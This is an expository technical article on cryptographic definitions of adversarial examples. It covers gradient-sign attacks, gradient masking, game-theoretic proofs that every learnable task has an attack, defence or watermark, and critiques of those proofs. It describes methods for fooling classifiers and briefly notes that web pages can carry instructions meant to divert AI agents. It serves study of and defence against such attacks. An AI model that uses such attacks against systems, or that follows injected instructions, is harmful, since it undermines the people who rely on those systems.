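# Undetectable and Unremovable Adversarial Examples: Cryptographic Definitions, Attacks and Defences

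## What are adversarial examples, and why study them with the tools of cryptography?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are images. A classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, correctly names the animal in a photograph, then names a different animal after a change too small to see. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2013, mostly by experiment. A smaller group of theorists studies them the way cryptographers study ciphers. They model an attacker and a defender, each with limited computing power, as players in a game with fixed rules, and try to prove which can win.

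Much of this theory comes from two papers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) sets up the game for classifiers. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) changes some of its rules and extends it to tasks where an input has many correct answers. (Greg Gluch, also spelled Głuch, is an author of both.) Both papers are about when an attacker can produce inputs that no efficient defender can either tell apart from ordinary ones or answer correctly.

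### Small changes and wrong labels

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network $f$ classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified all the examples they made for it as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on that 0-to-1 scale. On handwritten digits, a chosen distortion of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, while random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of the answers right.

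Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper recipe. Training a network means lowering a cost $J$, which measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it makes the answer worse. The attacker moves every pixel one small step $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

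$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. Against GoogLeNet, another image network, they used $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The resulting picture, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, looks like the same panda as before, and the network's label for it is "gibbon".

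Their explanation starts with a model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, where the weights have average size $m$. Shifting each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With $n = 100{,}000$, $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the sum moves by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed. For a simple linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, shifts with a larger step ($\epsilon = 0.25$) raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

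Szegedy and colleagues also found that a fair number of the examples they had built against one network fooled others they had trained separately, some on different data. Examples built against a digit network with layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, where stronger random noise caused no errors. This is far from an attack that beats every model, but it raises the theoretical question of whether one could exist.

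### Two threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. Most work on images uses bounded perturbations, where the attacker starts from a natural input $x$ and may change it by at most $\epsilon$ in some measure of distance. The correct label of the result is then the label of $x$, because the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

In the other model, the attacker may submit any input. An AI agent that reads web pages faces such an attacker, since whoever writes a page can put any text on it, including instructions meant to divert the agent. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, adopt an earlier classification of five settings, from indistinguishable perturbations to unconstrained input, and note that research has historically focused on settings near the indistinguishable end.

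Once arbitrary inputs are allowed, the correct label can no longer come from a neighbouring image, so the theory needs a labelling that covers every possible input. The definition of a successful attack must also exclude gibberish, on which no defender could be expected to do well. The cryptographic papers therefore count an attack only if its inputs pass for natural ones, which means they must resemble the whole distribution of images but need not be close to any particular image.

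Neither of these two ideas implies the other. The altered panda looks untouched to a person, but a program may still be able to detect it. Szegedy and colleagues described their examples as sitting in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, and a statistical test might well pick such inputs out. Conversely, an input can be far from every picture in a collection and still pass every efficient test for belonging to it.

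### Why experiments were not enough

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as clean ones. It reduced one digit-recognition network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), later researchers found that networks trained this way held up better against attackers who could see inside the network than against attackers who couldn't, the opposite of what one would expect. The explanation was "gradient masking", in which training makes the gradient a poor guide for the attack but leaves many of the errors in place. An attack that added a random step got past the defence.

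Later rounds have had similar results. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of defences that do extra computation on each input. Against attacks adapted to them, none of the defences tested improved on fixed models, and all of them needed more computation to answer. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the pattern a "competitive cycle", attribute it to the lack of a reliable standard of evaluation, and ask for a theoretical framework. Certified defences come with a proof, but the proof covers only perturbations up to a stated size, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that running such models takes several orders of magnitude more computation.

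Experiments can only show that a defence survives the attacks people have tried, or that an attack beats the defences tried so far. Cipher designers faced the same problem long before. Modern cryptography deals with it by defining security against every opponent whose computing power stays below some bound, including opponents nobody has thought of yet. The bound is necessary because an opponent with unlimited time could try every key.

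The drawback is that a proof needs an exact description of the task, and nobody can write down the distribution of animal photographs. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore weaken the cryptographers' notion of a distinguisher, giving it roughly the abilities of a human reviewer or of an existing detection system. The two Gluch papers keep the strict notion and use artificial tasks instead.

### Learning tasks, error and circuit size

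For each input length $n$, a learning task is a probability distribution over pairs $(\mathcal{D}, h)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over $n$-bit strings and $h$ is the correct labelling, a function that gives each string a 0 or a 1. Before the game starts, one pair is drawn at random from the task. Both parties know the task but not the pair, and they can learn about the pair only through the example oracle, which on each request draws an $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$ and returns $x$ and $h(x)$. An input drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ is called a natural input.

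As a small example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to $2^n - 1$, all equally likely, and a secret cut-off $k$ is chosen at random. The correct label of $x$ is 1 if $x \ge k$ and 0 otherwise. Each labelled sample narrows down where $k$ can be.

The error of a model $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a natural input:

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr_{x \leftarrow \mathcal{D}}\,[f(x) \neq h(x)].$$

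If the model uses a cut-off $j$ in place of $k$, its error is $|j-k|/2^n$. Suppose this is 0.1%. The model is then very accurate on natural inputs, but it is wrong on every number between $j$ and $k$, so an attacker who can find that gap can make it fail every time. Error is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, so a low error doesn't guarantee accuracy on inputs that someone else chooses.

Both papers measure computing power by circuit size. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates such as AND and NOT, and its size is the number of gates, including input gates in the 2025 paper. Each party is a family of circuits, one for each $n$, which may also read random bits and samples from the oracle. Gate count matches running time up to a small (polylogarithmic) factor. "Polynomial time" would be too coarse a measure, because some of the main theorems set a party of size $S$ against opponents of size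 about $\sqrt{S}$, and if one of these sizes is polynomial in $n$, so is the other. A task is learnable by circuits of size $S$ if some circuit of that size, given the oracle, outputs a low-error model with high probability.

Using circuits is also why a task is defined as a distribution over pairs rather than a single pair. A circuit for inputs of length $n$ can have any fixed information built into it, so if there were only one possible $h$, the circuit could have the answers built in and there would be nothing to learn.

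### Distinguishers and advantage

A distinguisher is a circuit $C$ that receives an input and outputs one bit, a guess at which of two distributions, $\mathcal{D}^0$ or $\mathcal{D}^1$, the input came from. Głuch and colleagues define its success by a game. A sender picks a bit $b$ by a fair coin toss, draws $x$ from $\mathcal{D}^b$ and passes $x$ to $C$, which wins if $C(x) = b$. Blind guessing wins half the time, so only the excess counts:

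$$\Pr[C(x) = b] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the advantage of $C$. Two distributions are $\gamma$-indistinguishable for circuits of size $S$ if no circuit of that size has an advantage above $\gamma$.

For a toy case, let $\mathcal{D}^0$ be uniform over all strings of $n$ bits, and let $\mathcal{D}^1$ be uniform over the strings with an even number of ones. Let $C$ output 1 when the number of ones is even. If $b = 1$, $C$ is always right. If $b = 0$, the string has an even number of ones half the time anyway, so $C$ is right with probability $\tfrac12$. Altogether

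$$\Pr[C(x)=b] = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac14.$$

This $C$ needs $n$ input gates and $n-1$ gates to combine them, so its size is $2n-1$. Any circuit with fewer than $n$ gates leaves at least one bit of $x$ unread. The bits it reads are uniformly random under both distributions, so its advantage is exactly zero. Whether two distributions are distinguishable can therefore depend entirely on how large the circuit is allowed to be.

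The success of $C$ can also be written as a difference between two probabilities, which causes some confusion over factors of two. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that $C$ outputs 1 on inputs from $\mathcal{D}^0$ and $\mathcal{D}^1$. Then $C$ wins with probability $\tfrac12(1-p_0) + \tfrac12 p_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_1 - p_0)$, so the difference $p_1 - p_0$ is $2\gamma$, which is $\tfrac12$ in the toy case. The 2025 paper uses the absolute difference throughout, as do the formal definitions in the appendix of the 2024 paper.

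Cryptographers usually want an opponent's advantage to be negligible. A function $\mu(n)$ is negligible if, for every power $c$, it stays below $1/n^c$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible (it is below $1/n^{10}$ from $n = 59$ onwards), but $1/n^{10}$ is not. If an opponent's chance of success is negligible on each attempt, it is still negligible after any polynomial number of attempts.

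### Encryption and reductions

Public-key encryption lets strangers send someone secret messages. The receiver runs a key generator, which produces a public key $\mathsf{pk}$ and a secret key $\mathsf{sk}$, and publishes the first. Anyone can then turn a bit $m$ into a ciphertext $\mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, m)$, and the secret key recovers $m$. Security means that no efficient adversary who holds the public key can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. For every adversary $A$ of polynomial size,

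$$\big|\Pr[A(\mathsf{pk}, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk},0)) = 1] - \Pr[A(\mathsf{pk}, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk},1)) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$, the security parameter, sets the length of the keys and $\mathrm{negl}$ stands for some negligible function. Put as a guessing game, an adversary who receives the encryption of a random bit guesses that bit wrongly with probability at least $\tfrac12 - \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$. Encryption has to be randomised for this to be possible. Otherwise the adversary could encrypt 0 and 1 under the public key and see which result matched.

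Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, adds a procedure that turns an encryption of $x$ and any circuit $C$ into an encryption of $C(x)$ without using the secret key. A party can therefore run a whole computation, such as a classifier, on data it cannot read.

Security of this kind depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A reduction proves security from this assumption by turning any successful opponent into an algorithm that breaks the assumption. For example, the following short reduction shows that if a scheme hides one bit, it also hides two bits encrypted separately. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a circuit $B$ outputs 1 when it receives the public key and fresh encryptions of $a$ and $b$.

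1. Suppose $B$ tells two encrypted 0s from two encrypted 1s, so that $|P(0,0) - P(1,1)| = d$.
2. Go through the mixed pair: $d \le |P(0,0) - P(0,1)| + |P(0,1) - P(1,1)|$.
3. One of the two terms is therefore at least $d/2$. Say it is the first (the other case works the same way).
4. Build an adversary $A$ that receives $\mathsf{pk}$ and an unknown ciphertext $c$, makes its own encryption of 0, and outputs $B(\mathsf{pk}, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk},0), c)$.
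5. $A$ tells an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with a difference of at least $d/2$, which contradicts the security of the scheme unless $d$ is negligible.

The adversary $A$ is larger than $B$ by one encryption and at least half as successful. Such losses need tracking, especially when the theorem compares $S$ with $\sqrt{S}$, because a reduction that squared the opponent's size would eliminate the gap. When the theorem concerns adversarial examples, $B$ is a defender that answers the attacker's inputs too well or detects them too often, and the reduction turns it into a code-breaker.

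## How does an approximate equilibrium yield an attack, a watermark or a defence?

Security proofs like the one above start from a hardness assumption. Głuch and colleagues prove, without any cryptographic assumptions, that every learnable classification task has at least one of a defence, a watermark, or an attack that works on every defender. The proof sets up a game between attackers and defenders, takes a nearly optimal strategy for each side, and shows that one of these strategies can be turned into a defence, a watermark or such an attack.

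### The three outcomes

In each case, one party sends a batch of $q$ inputs, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_q)$, and the other party must respond to it. The fraction of wrong labels in a list of answers $\mathbf{y}$ is $\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$, and $\epsilon$ is the error that a trained model may have on natural inputs.

In an adversarial defence, the defender trains a model $f$ with error at most $\epsilon$ and publishes it. The attacker studies $f$ and sends a batch of inputs, and the defender replies with a flag $b$, where $b = 1$ means the batch looks like an attack. The defender should leave natural batches unflagged (completeness). It should also be hard for any attacker within the size bound to find a batch that the defender does not flag and on which $f$ errs on more than a $7\epsilon$ fraction of the inputs (soundness).

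In a transferable attack, the attacker does not see any model. It sends a batch on which every defender within the size bound has at least some fixed probability of getting more than a $2\epsilon$ fraction of the labels wrong. No distinguisher within the bound can reliably tell the batch from a natural one.

A watermark helps a model's owner identify copies. The owner publishes an accurate $f$ but keeps a secret batch $\mathbf{x}$ to send later to anyone suspected of copying $f$. A copier within the size bound should be unable to answer the batch correctly (unremovability) or to notice the test (undetectability), even with access to $f$. Someone who trained a model from scratch should be able to answer the batch correctly (uniqueness), because otherwise the test would also lead the owner to accuse people who hadn't copied $f$.

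The theorem fixes a size $S$ and assumes that a circuit of size about $\sqrt{S}/\log S$ learns the task to error $\epsilon$ with probability at least 47/48. It then states that at least one of these exists:

| Outcome | Size of the party that succeeds | Size of its opponents | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $O(S)$ | $o(\sqrt{S}/\log S)$ | Natural batch goes unflagged: at least 13/24. Attacker fools $f$ unflagged: at most 11/24 |
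| Watermark | $S$ | $o(\sqrt{S}/\log S)$ | $f$ is accurate: at least 10/24. Copier answers well: at most 19/24. Independent trainer answers well: at least 21/24 |
| Transferable attack | $S$ | $S$ | Defender gets more than $2\epsilon$ wrong: at least 3/24 |

Here $O(S)$ means at most a constant times $S$, and $o(\cdot)$ means of smaller order. The argument treats each input length $n$ separately, and the outcome may differ between lengths, so the formal claim is that one of the three outcomes holds for at least a third of all lengths.

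These probabilities are weak by cryptographic standards. A copier may pass the watermark test 79% of the time, while an honest trainer is guaranteed to pass only 87.5% of the time. So the theorem mainly shows which outcomes exist.

### Zero-sum games and their value

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of numbers describes the whole game. Suppose an attacker has two ways of making inputs, $A_1$ and $A_2$, a defender has two detectors, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and each entry gives the probability that the defender copes:

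| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| $A_2$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The attacker wants to minimise the probability that the defender copes. If the attacker has to commit first, it should choose $A_2$, because the defender's best reply then copes with probability 0.8, compared with 0.9 after $A_1$. If the defender has to commit first, it should choose $B_1$, and the attacker's best reply then lowers the probability to 0.4, half of what the defender achieves by moving second.

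That advantage disappears once the players can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the available strategies, which are called pure. If the attacker plays $A_1$ with probability $p$, the defender copes with probability $0.4 + 0.5p$ using $B_1$ and $0.8 - 0.5p$ using $B_2$. Both equal 0.6 at $p = 0.4$, so the attacker can announce this mixture in advance and still hold the defender to 0.6. A defender who chooses between the detectors with a fair coin also copes with probability 0.6 against either attack.

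John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees meet in every finite zero-sum game. If $M_{ij}$ is the payoff when the minimising player uses row $i$ and the maximising player uses column $j$, then

$$\min_{p}\max_{j} \sum_i p_i M_{ij} \;=\; \max_{r}\min_{i} \sum_j r_j M_{ij} \;=\; V,$$

where $p$ and $r$ range over mixed strategies. The number $V$ is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player gains by deviating.

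If every mixture of adversarial-example attackers has some defender that copes with it, even if the defender differs each time, this min-max theorem gives a single mixed defender that copes with all the attackers. When no such defender exists, the theorem gives a single mixed attacker that no defender copes with.

### Earlier games between attackers and classifiers

Earlier work had already analysed attack and defence in this way, with much smaller sets of strategies. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020), both players add a small shift to an input $x$ at the same time. The attacker may use any function that assigns each $x$ a shift of length at most $\epsilon$. The defender must use the same shift for all inputs, but may pick it at random. The attacker wins if the label changes.

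Pal and Vidal prove that, if the boundary between the two labels is flat near every data point, two known methods form an equilibrium: an attack that follows the gradient, like the one-step recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, and a form of randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input before classifying it. The defender picks the noise from the shifts that protect the largest share of the data, rather than from the usual bell curve, so the best noise depends on the classifier. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the defence raised approximate accuracy under the equilibrium attack from 53.3% to 71.2%. An iterated attack that seems stronger did worse against the same defence, leaving approximate accuracy at 94.0%, which fits the theory.

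Gluch and colleagues describe two further examples. Bose and colleagues (2020) train a generator of adversarial examples against every classifier in a chosen class, and characterise the best generator as one player's strategy in an equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues (2021) study games in which an equilibrium may require a randomised classifier, because no pair of pure strategies is stable. In all of these examples, the strategies are perturbations or models from a fixed family. In the three-way theorem, however, each player may choose any circuit up to a given size $s$, so the result covers every efficient attacker and defender.

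### Too many circuits to mix

This requires a very large table. A circuit has at most $s$ gates. Each gate is an AND, OR or NOT and takes its inputs from at most two gates, so there are at most $3s^2$ ways to set it up and at most $(3s^2)^s$ circuits. For $s = 1{,}000$, this bound is about $10^{6477}$.

The game is still finite, so an equilibrium exists. But an equilibrium strategy may assign probability to a large share of those circuits, and a party storing this mixture would be far larger than any useful size bound. The proof therefore needs an equilibrium strategy that a circuit of moderate size can play.

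Richard Lipton and Neal Young found in 1994 that a short list of pure strategies is nearly as good as the optimal mixture. Their lemma, for payoffs between 0 and 1, is as follows. Let the maximising player have $c$ columns and let $\eta > 0$. If

$$k > \frac{\ln c}{2\eta^2},$$

then there is a list of $k$ rows, possibly with repetitions, such that picking a row uniformly from the list keeps the expected payoff at or below $V + \eta$ against every column. The same holds for the other player, with the signs reversed.

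1. Take an optimal mixed strategy $p$ for the minimising player and draw $k$ rows from it independently.
2. Fix one column $j$. The $k$ payoffs in that column are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean at most $V$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent numbers strays from its mean, gives a probability of at most $e^{-2k\eta^2}$ that their average reaches $V + \eta$.
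3. There are $c$ columns. By the union bound, which adds up the separate probabilities, the chance that the average is too high in at least one column is at most $c\,e^{-2k\eta^2}$.
4. For $k > \ln c/(2\eta^2)$ this is less than 1. So at least one possible draw is bad in no column, and that draw is the list.

In the two-by-two game, the attacker's optimal mixture puts weight 0.4 on $A_1$. The three-entry list $A_1, A_2, A_2$ puts weight 1/3 on $A_1$. Against this list, the defender's best reply copes with probability $0.8 - 0.5/3 \approx 0.633$, which is within 0.034 of the game's value.

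The lemma is useful here because $k$ depends on the logarithm of the number of opposing strategies. A pair of such lists forms an approximate equilibrium, from which neither player gains more than $2\eta$ by deviating. The argument shows that good lists exist but gives no practical way to find them, so even if a task has a defence by this route, the theorem's proof doesn't show how to build it.

### Where the quadratic gap comes from

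Głuch and colleagues take $\eta = 1/32$, so $1/(2\eta^2) = 512$. With $s = 1{,}000$ and $c = (3s^2)^s$,

$$k > 512 \times 1{,}000 \times \ln(3{,}000{,}000) \approx 512 \times 14{,}914 \approx 7.64 \text{ million}.$$

The list can be longer than necessary, so we can round its length up to $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, circuits. One large circuit can then contain them all, toss 23 coins to choose one, and return its output. The large circuit needs about 8.4 billion gates, plus some for the selection, to perform acceptably against every opponent of 1,000 gates.

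In general, describing an opponent with $s$ gates takes on the order of $s \log s$ bits, so the list needs on the order of $s \log s$ entries. Each entry is itself a circuit of size $s$, and the selection costs at most another logarithmic factor, so the whole strategy has size

$$O(s \log s) \cdot s \cdot O(\log s) = O(s^2 \log^2 s).$$

Setting this equal to $S$ gives $s \approx \sqrt{S}/\log S$. This is the quadratic gap. The players in the game have size about $\sqrt{S}$, and the nearly optimal mixture of such players has size about $S$. (The preprint has $2^6$ where the formula gives $2^9$, and a cubed logarithm where the product gives a square. With both corrected, the bound of $O(S)$ holds.)

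So the gap comes from the method of proof and may or may not reflect a property of the tasks. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the stronger party's advantage is less than quadratic.

### The payoff

A pure strategy for the attacker $A$ is a circuit that draws labelled samples and outputs both a model $f$ and a batch $\mathbf{x}$. The attacker therefore plays the role of a watermark's owner. A pure strategy for the defender $B$ is a circuit that receives $f$ and a batch and outputs answers $\mathbf{y}$ and a flag $b$. A fair coin decides whether the batch comes from $A$ or from nature, and $B$ doesn't see the coin. The payoff is the probability that $B$ wins:

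$$\begin{aligned} G(A,B) ={}& \tfrac12 \Pr_{\mathbf{x} \leftarrow A}\big[\mathrm{err}(f) > \epsilon \ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) \le 2\epsilon \ \text{ or }\ b = 1\big] \\ &+ \tfrac12 \Pr_{\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathcal{D}^q}\big[\mathrm{err}(f) > \epsilon \ \text{ or }\ (\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) \le 2\epsilon \ \text{ and }\ b = 0)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

$B$ wins on a batch from the attacker $A$ by answering accurately or by flagging the batch, but on a natural batch $B$ must answer accurately and not flag it. $B$ also wins whenever $A$ supplies an inaccurate model, so $A$ cannot win by publishing a useless one.

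A defender that copies $f$'s answers and never flags anything nearly always wins on natural batches, so the value is at least about 1/2. A defender that recognised every attack would score about 1. The proof splits into two cases at a value of 19/24 (about 0.79). We call the two list strategies $A^*$ and $B^*$ and, for now, treat them as an exact equilibrium.

### When the value is high, there is a defence

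Suppose $G(A^*, B^*) \ge 19/24$, so that $B^*$ scores at least 19/24 against every attacker of size $s$. The defence works like this:

1. Run the learner to get $f$, and publish $f$.
2. When a batch $\mathbf{x}$ arrives, run $B^*$ on $f$ and $\mathbf{x}$ to get answers $\mathbf{y}$ and a flag $b$.
3. Flag the batch if $b = 1$, or if $\mathbf{y}$ and $f(\mathbf{x})$ differ on more than $3\epsilon$ of the inputs.

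The last rule uses the fact that a classification task has one correct label per input. When $B^*$ and $f$ disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

For completeness, let $u$ be the probability that a natural batch goes unflagged, and let $B^*$ play against an attacker that trains $f$ honestly and simply sends natural inputs. $B^*$ wins the first half of the payoff with probability at most 1. To win the second half, it needs either an inaccurate $f$, which has probability at most 1/48, or a batch on which $b = 0$ and $\mathbf{y}$ has at most $2\epsilon$ errors. If $f$ has at most $\epsilon$ errors on that batch, then $\mathbf{y}$ and $f(\mathbf{x})$ differ on at most $3\epsilon$ of it, so the defence leaves it unflagged. Therefore

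$$G \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{48} + u\right).$$

If $u$ were below 13/24, this would be less than $75/96$. But 19/24 is $76/96$, and $B^*$ scores at least that much against every small attacker, which is a contradiction. (Strictly, a model with average error $\epsilon$ can do worse than $\epsilon$ on a particular batch. The preprint passes over this. A learner with error $\epsilon/2$ and batches of some tens of times $1/\epsilon$ inputs would make it rare.)

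For soundness, let $v$ be the probability that some small attacker finds a batch on which $f$ errs on more than $7\epsilon$ of the inputs and the defence stays quiet. In that event $b = 0$, and $\mathbf{y}$ agrees with $f(\mathbf{x})$ except on at most $3\epsilon$ of the batch, so $\mathbf{y}$ is itself wrong on more than $4\epsilon$. That loses $B^*$ the first half of the payoff, unless $f$ was inaccurate to begin with:

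$$G \le \tfrac12\left(1 - v + \tfrac{1}{48}\right) + \tfrac12.$$

When $v$ is above 11/24, the right-hand side again falls below $75/96$, which gives the same contradiction. The combined attacker, which runs the learner and then the attack on $f$, still has size about $\sqrt{S}/\log S$, so it is one of $B^*$'s possible opponents.

A defence that ignores the batch and flags it on a coin toss leaves natural batches unflagged with probability 1/2 and lets successful attacks through with probability at most 1/2. The theorem's 13/24 and 11/24 are each better by 1/24.

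### When the value is low, there is a watermark or an attack

Now suppose $G(A^*, B^*) < 19/24$, so that every defender of size $s$ scores less than 19/24 against $A^*$. The proof applies this bound to particular defenders and derives a property of $A^*$ from each.

One of them copies $f$'s answers and tosses a coin for the flag. It always wins if $f$ is inaccurate and wins about half the time otherwise. If $P$ is the probability that $f$ is accurate, it scores about $1 - P/2$. Since $1 - P/2 < 19/24$, we get $P > 10/24$, so $A^*$ satisfies the theorem's accuracy condition.

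Another copies the answers of $f$ and uses a distinguisher's guess as its flag. It wins on the attacker's batch whenever the guess is right, and on a natural batch whenever the guess is right and $f$ answers well, which it nearly always does. So its score is at least about the probability that the distinguisher guesses correctly. Therefore no distinguisher of size $s$ can guess correctly with probability much above 19/24, which is the undetectability condition.

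The preprint argues for unremovability by contradiction. It supposes that some copier answers the secret batch well with probability above 19/24. Adding a flag that is never raised turns this copier into a defender that scores above 19/24, which is impossible.

The remaining condition is uniqueness. If some circuit of size $S$ answers the batches of $A^*$ with error at most $2\epsilon$ with probability at least 21/24, then $A^*$ is a watermark. If no such circuit exists, every circuit of size $S$ has error above $2\epsilon$ with probability at least 3/24. The attacker can then discard $f$ and send only $\mathbf{x}$, which gives a transferable attack. Whether $A^*$ yields a watermark or an attack therefore depends on whether a party with as much computing power as the attacker could have answered its batches.

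### What the proof supports

Several steps in the low-value case, and the choice of $\eta$, do not give quite what the theorem states.

The unremovability step has the most serious gap. A copier that answers the attacker's batches well with probability above 19/24 wins that half of the payoff, but the other half depends on how well it answers natural batches, which the step does not bound. The step works only for a copier that also answers natural batches well with probability at least 19/24.

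A simple case shows that the gap exists. Suppose $A^*$ sends undetectable inputs on which $f$ is always wrong. A defender wins on the attacker's inputs by disagreeing with $f$ or flagging, and on natural inputs by agreeing with $f$ and not flagging. Since it can't tell the two kinds apart, it scores about 1/2 whatever it does, well below 19/24. Yet if there are only two labels, a copier who knows $f$ can pass the watermark test every time by returning the opposite of every answer $f$ gives. This copier is useless on natural inputs, but the definition of unremovability doesn't require it to be accurate there. Public-key encryption can be used to build tasks where this happens.

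The example shows that the argument as printed doesn't establish the watermark case. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the same task may have one of the other two outcomes. A natural repair would be to require unremovability only against copiers that remain accurate on natural inputs. The payoff then gives an even better bound, under which a copier that is always right on natural batches can answer the secret batch well with probability at most $2 \times \tfrac{19}{24} - 1 = \tfrac{14}{24}$. This weaker requirement may be the one that matters in practice, since someone who steals a model presumably wants to use it.

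The attack case also has a problem with the size of the defenders. The theorem gives a transferable attack of size $S$ against defenders of size $S$. The proof supports this for the errors, because the failure of uniqueness covers every circuit of size $S$. (One sentence of the preprint applies it only to circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}/\log S$. That can't be the intended definition, because a copier of that size could then pass the test by training from scratch, and the watermark would not be unremovable.) But undetectability comes from the game, and only circuits of size $s \approx \sqrt{S}/\log S$ take part in the game. A distinguisher of size $S$ might recognise the attack every time without contradicting any step of the proof. Since an attack has to fool and evade the same defenders, the proof supports an attack of size $S$ only against defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}/\log S$.

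The degree of undetectability is weaker than stated as well. Guessing correctly with probability 19/24 corresponds to a difference of $2 \times \tfrac{19}{24} - 1 = \tfrac{28}{48}$ between the rates at which a distinguisher flags the attack and natural batches. The theorem states 19/48. Gluch and colleagues use 28/48 when they restate the result in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*

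Finally, $A^*$ and $B^*$ are only approximately optimal. Each list may fall short by $\eta = 1/32$, and both shortfalls count because the proof splits into cases by the score of one list against the other. In the high-value case, $B^*$ is then guaranteed only $\tfrac{76}{96} - \tfrac{6}{96} = \tfrac{70}{96}$ against other attackers, and this loss exceeds the $\tfrac{1}{96}$ margin in the contradictions above. With $70/96$, the same arithmetic gives a defence that leaves natural batches unflagged with probability at least 21/48 and misses successful attacks with probability up to 27/48. The coin-tossing defence does better on both counts. Splitting on the exact value of the game would remove one of the two shortfalls, and the guarantees would then equal those of the coin-tossing defence.

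Moving the threshold from $152/192$ to $151/192$ and taking $\eta = 1/384$ fixes this. In the high case $B^*$ then scores at least $\tfrac{151}{192} - \tfrac{1}{192} = \tfrac{75}{96}$, and in the low case every small defender scores less than $\tfrac{151}{192} + \tfrac{1}{192} = \tfrac{19}{24}$. These are the bounds that the two halves of the proof require. The lists become 144 times as long, or about 1.1 billion circuits in the example with 1,000 gates. The gap stays quadratic because that factor doesn't grow with $s$.

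That later paper by Gluch and colleagues settles two of these points and avoids the third. It proves that every learnable classification task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic gap, with no watermark as a third option. In this version, a defence consists of a published model and a flagging rule, and every attacker within the size bound either causes few errors in the model or noticeably changes the flag rate. The attacker in the paper's game outputs only an input and no model. The payoff is the probability that the defender labels this input correctly plus the defender's advantage in telling it from a natural one. The proof multiplies both terms by $1 + \theta$, where $\theta$ is the shortfall of the approximate equilibrium, and splits into cases according to whether the game's value is below 1. If it is, the attacker's list keeps every small defender's payoff below $1 + \theta$, and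 dividing by $1 + \theta$ brings the unscaled payoff below 1. The paper claims the attack only against defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}/\log S$, the size for which the game provides evidence.

They do not re-prove the watermark case, and an appendix comparing the two results uses the constants from the earlier proof as printed. The claim that the remaining tasks have a watermark in the sense of the original definition therefore still lacks a complete argument, although the argument for the choice between an attack and a defence is complete.

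## Which classification tasks provably have an attack that no efficient defender can answer or detect?

Every learnable classification task has an attack or a defence, and the theorem has to include attacks because some tasks have no defence. For these tasks, the attack takes only a few lines to describe. If public-key encryption is secure, no defender of polynomial size can answer the attack's inputs reliably or tell them from natural ones.

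### A task built from public-key encryption

Gluch and colleagues start from any secure public-key scheme that encrypts single bits. The task draws a key pair $(\mathsf{pk}, \mathsf{sk})$ at random. A natural input contains the public key, a random bit $y$ and an encryption of the same bit:

$$x = (\mathsf{pk},\, y,\, c), \qquad c \leftarrow \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, y).$$

Its label is $y$. The labelling must also cover strings that never occur naturally, so the general rule is to decrypt:

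$$h(\mathsf{pk}', y, c) = \begin{cases} \mathsf{Dec}(\mathsf{sk}, c) & \text{if } \mathsf{pk}' = \mathsf{pk}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

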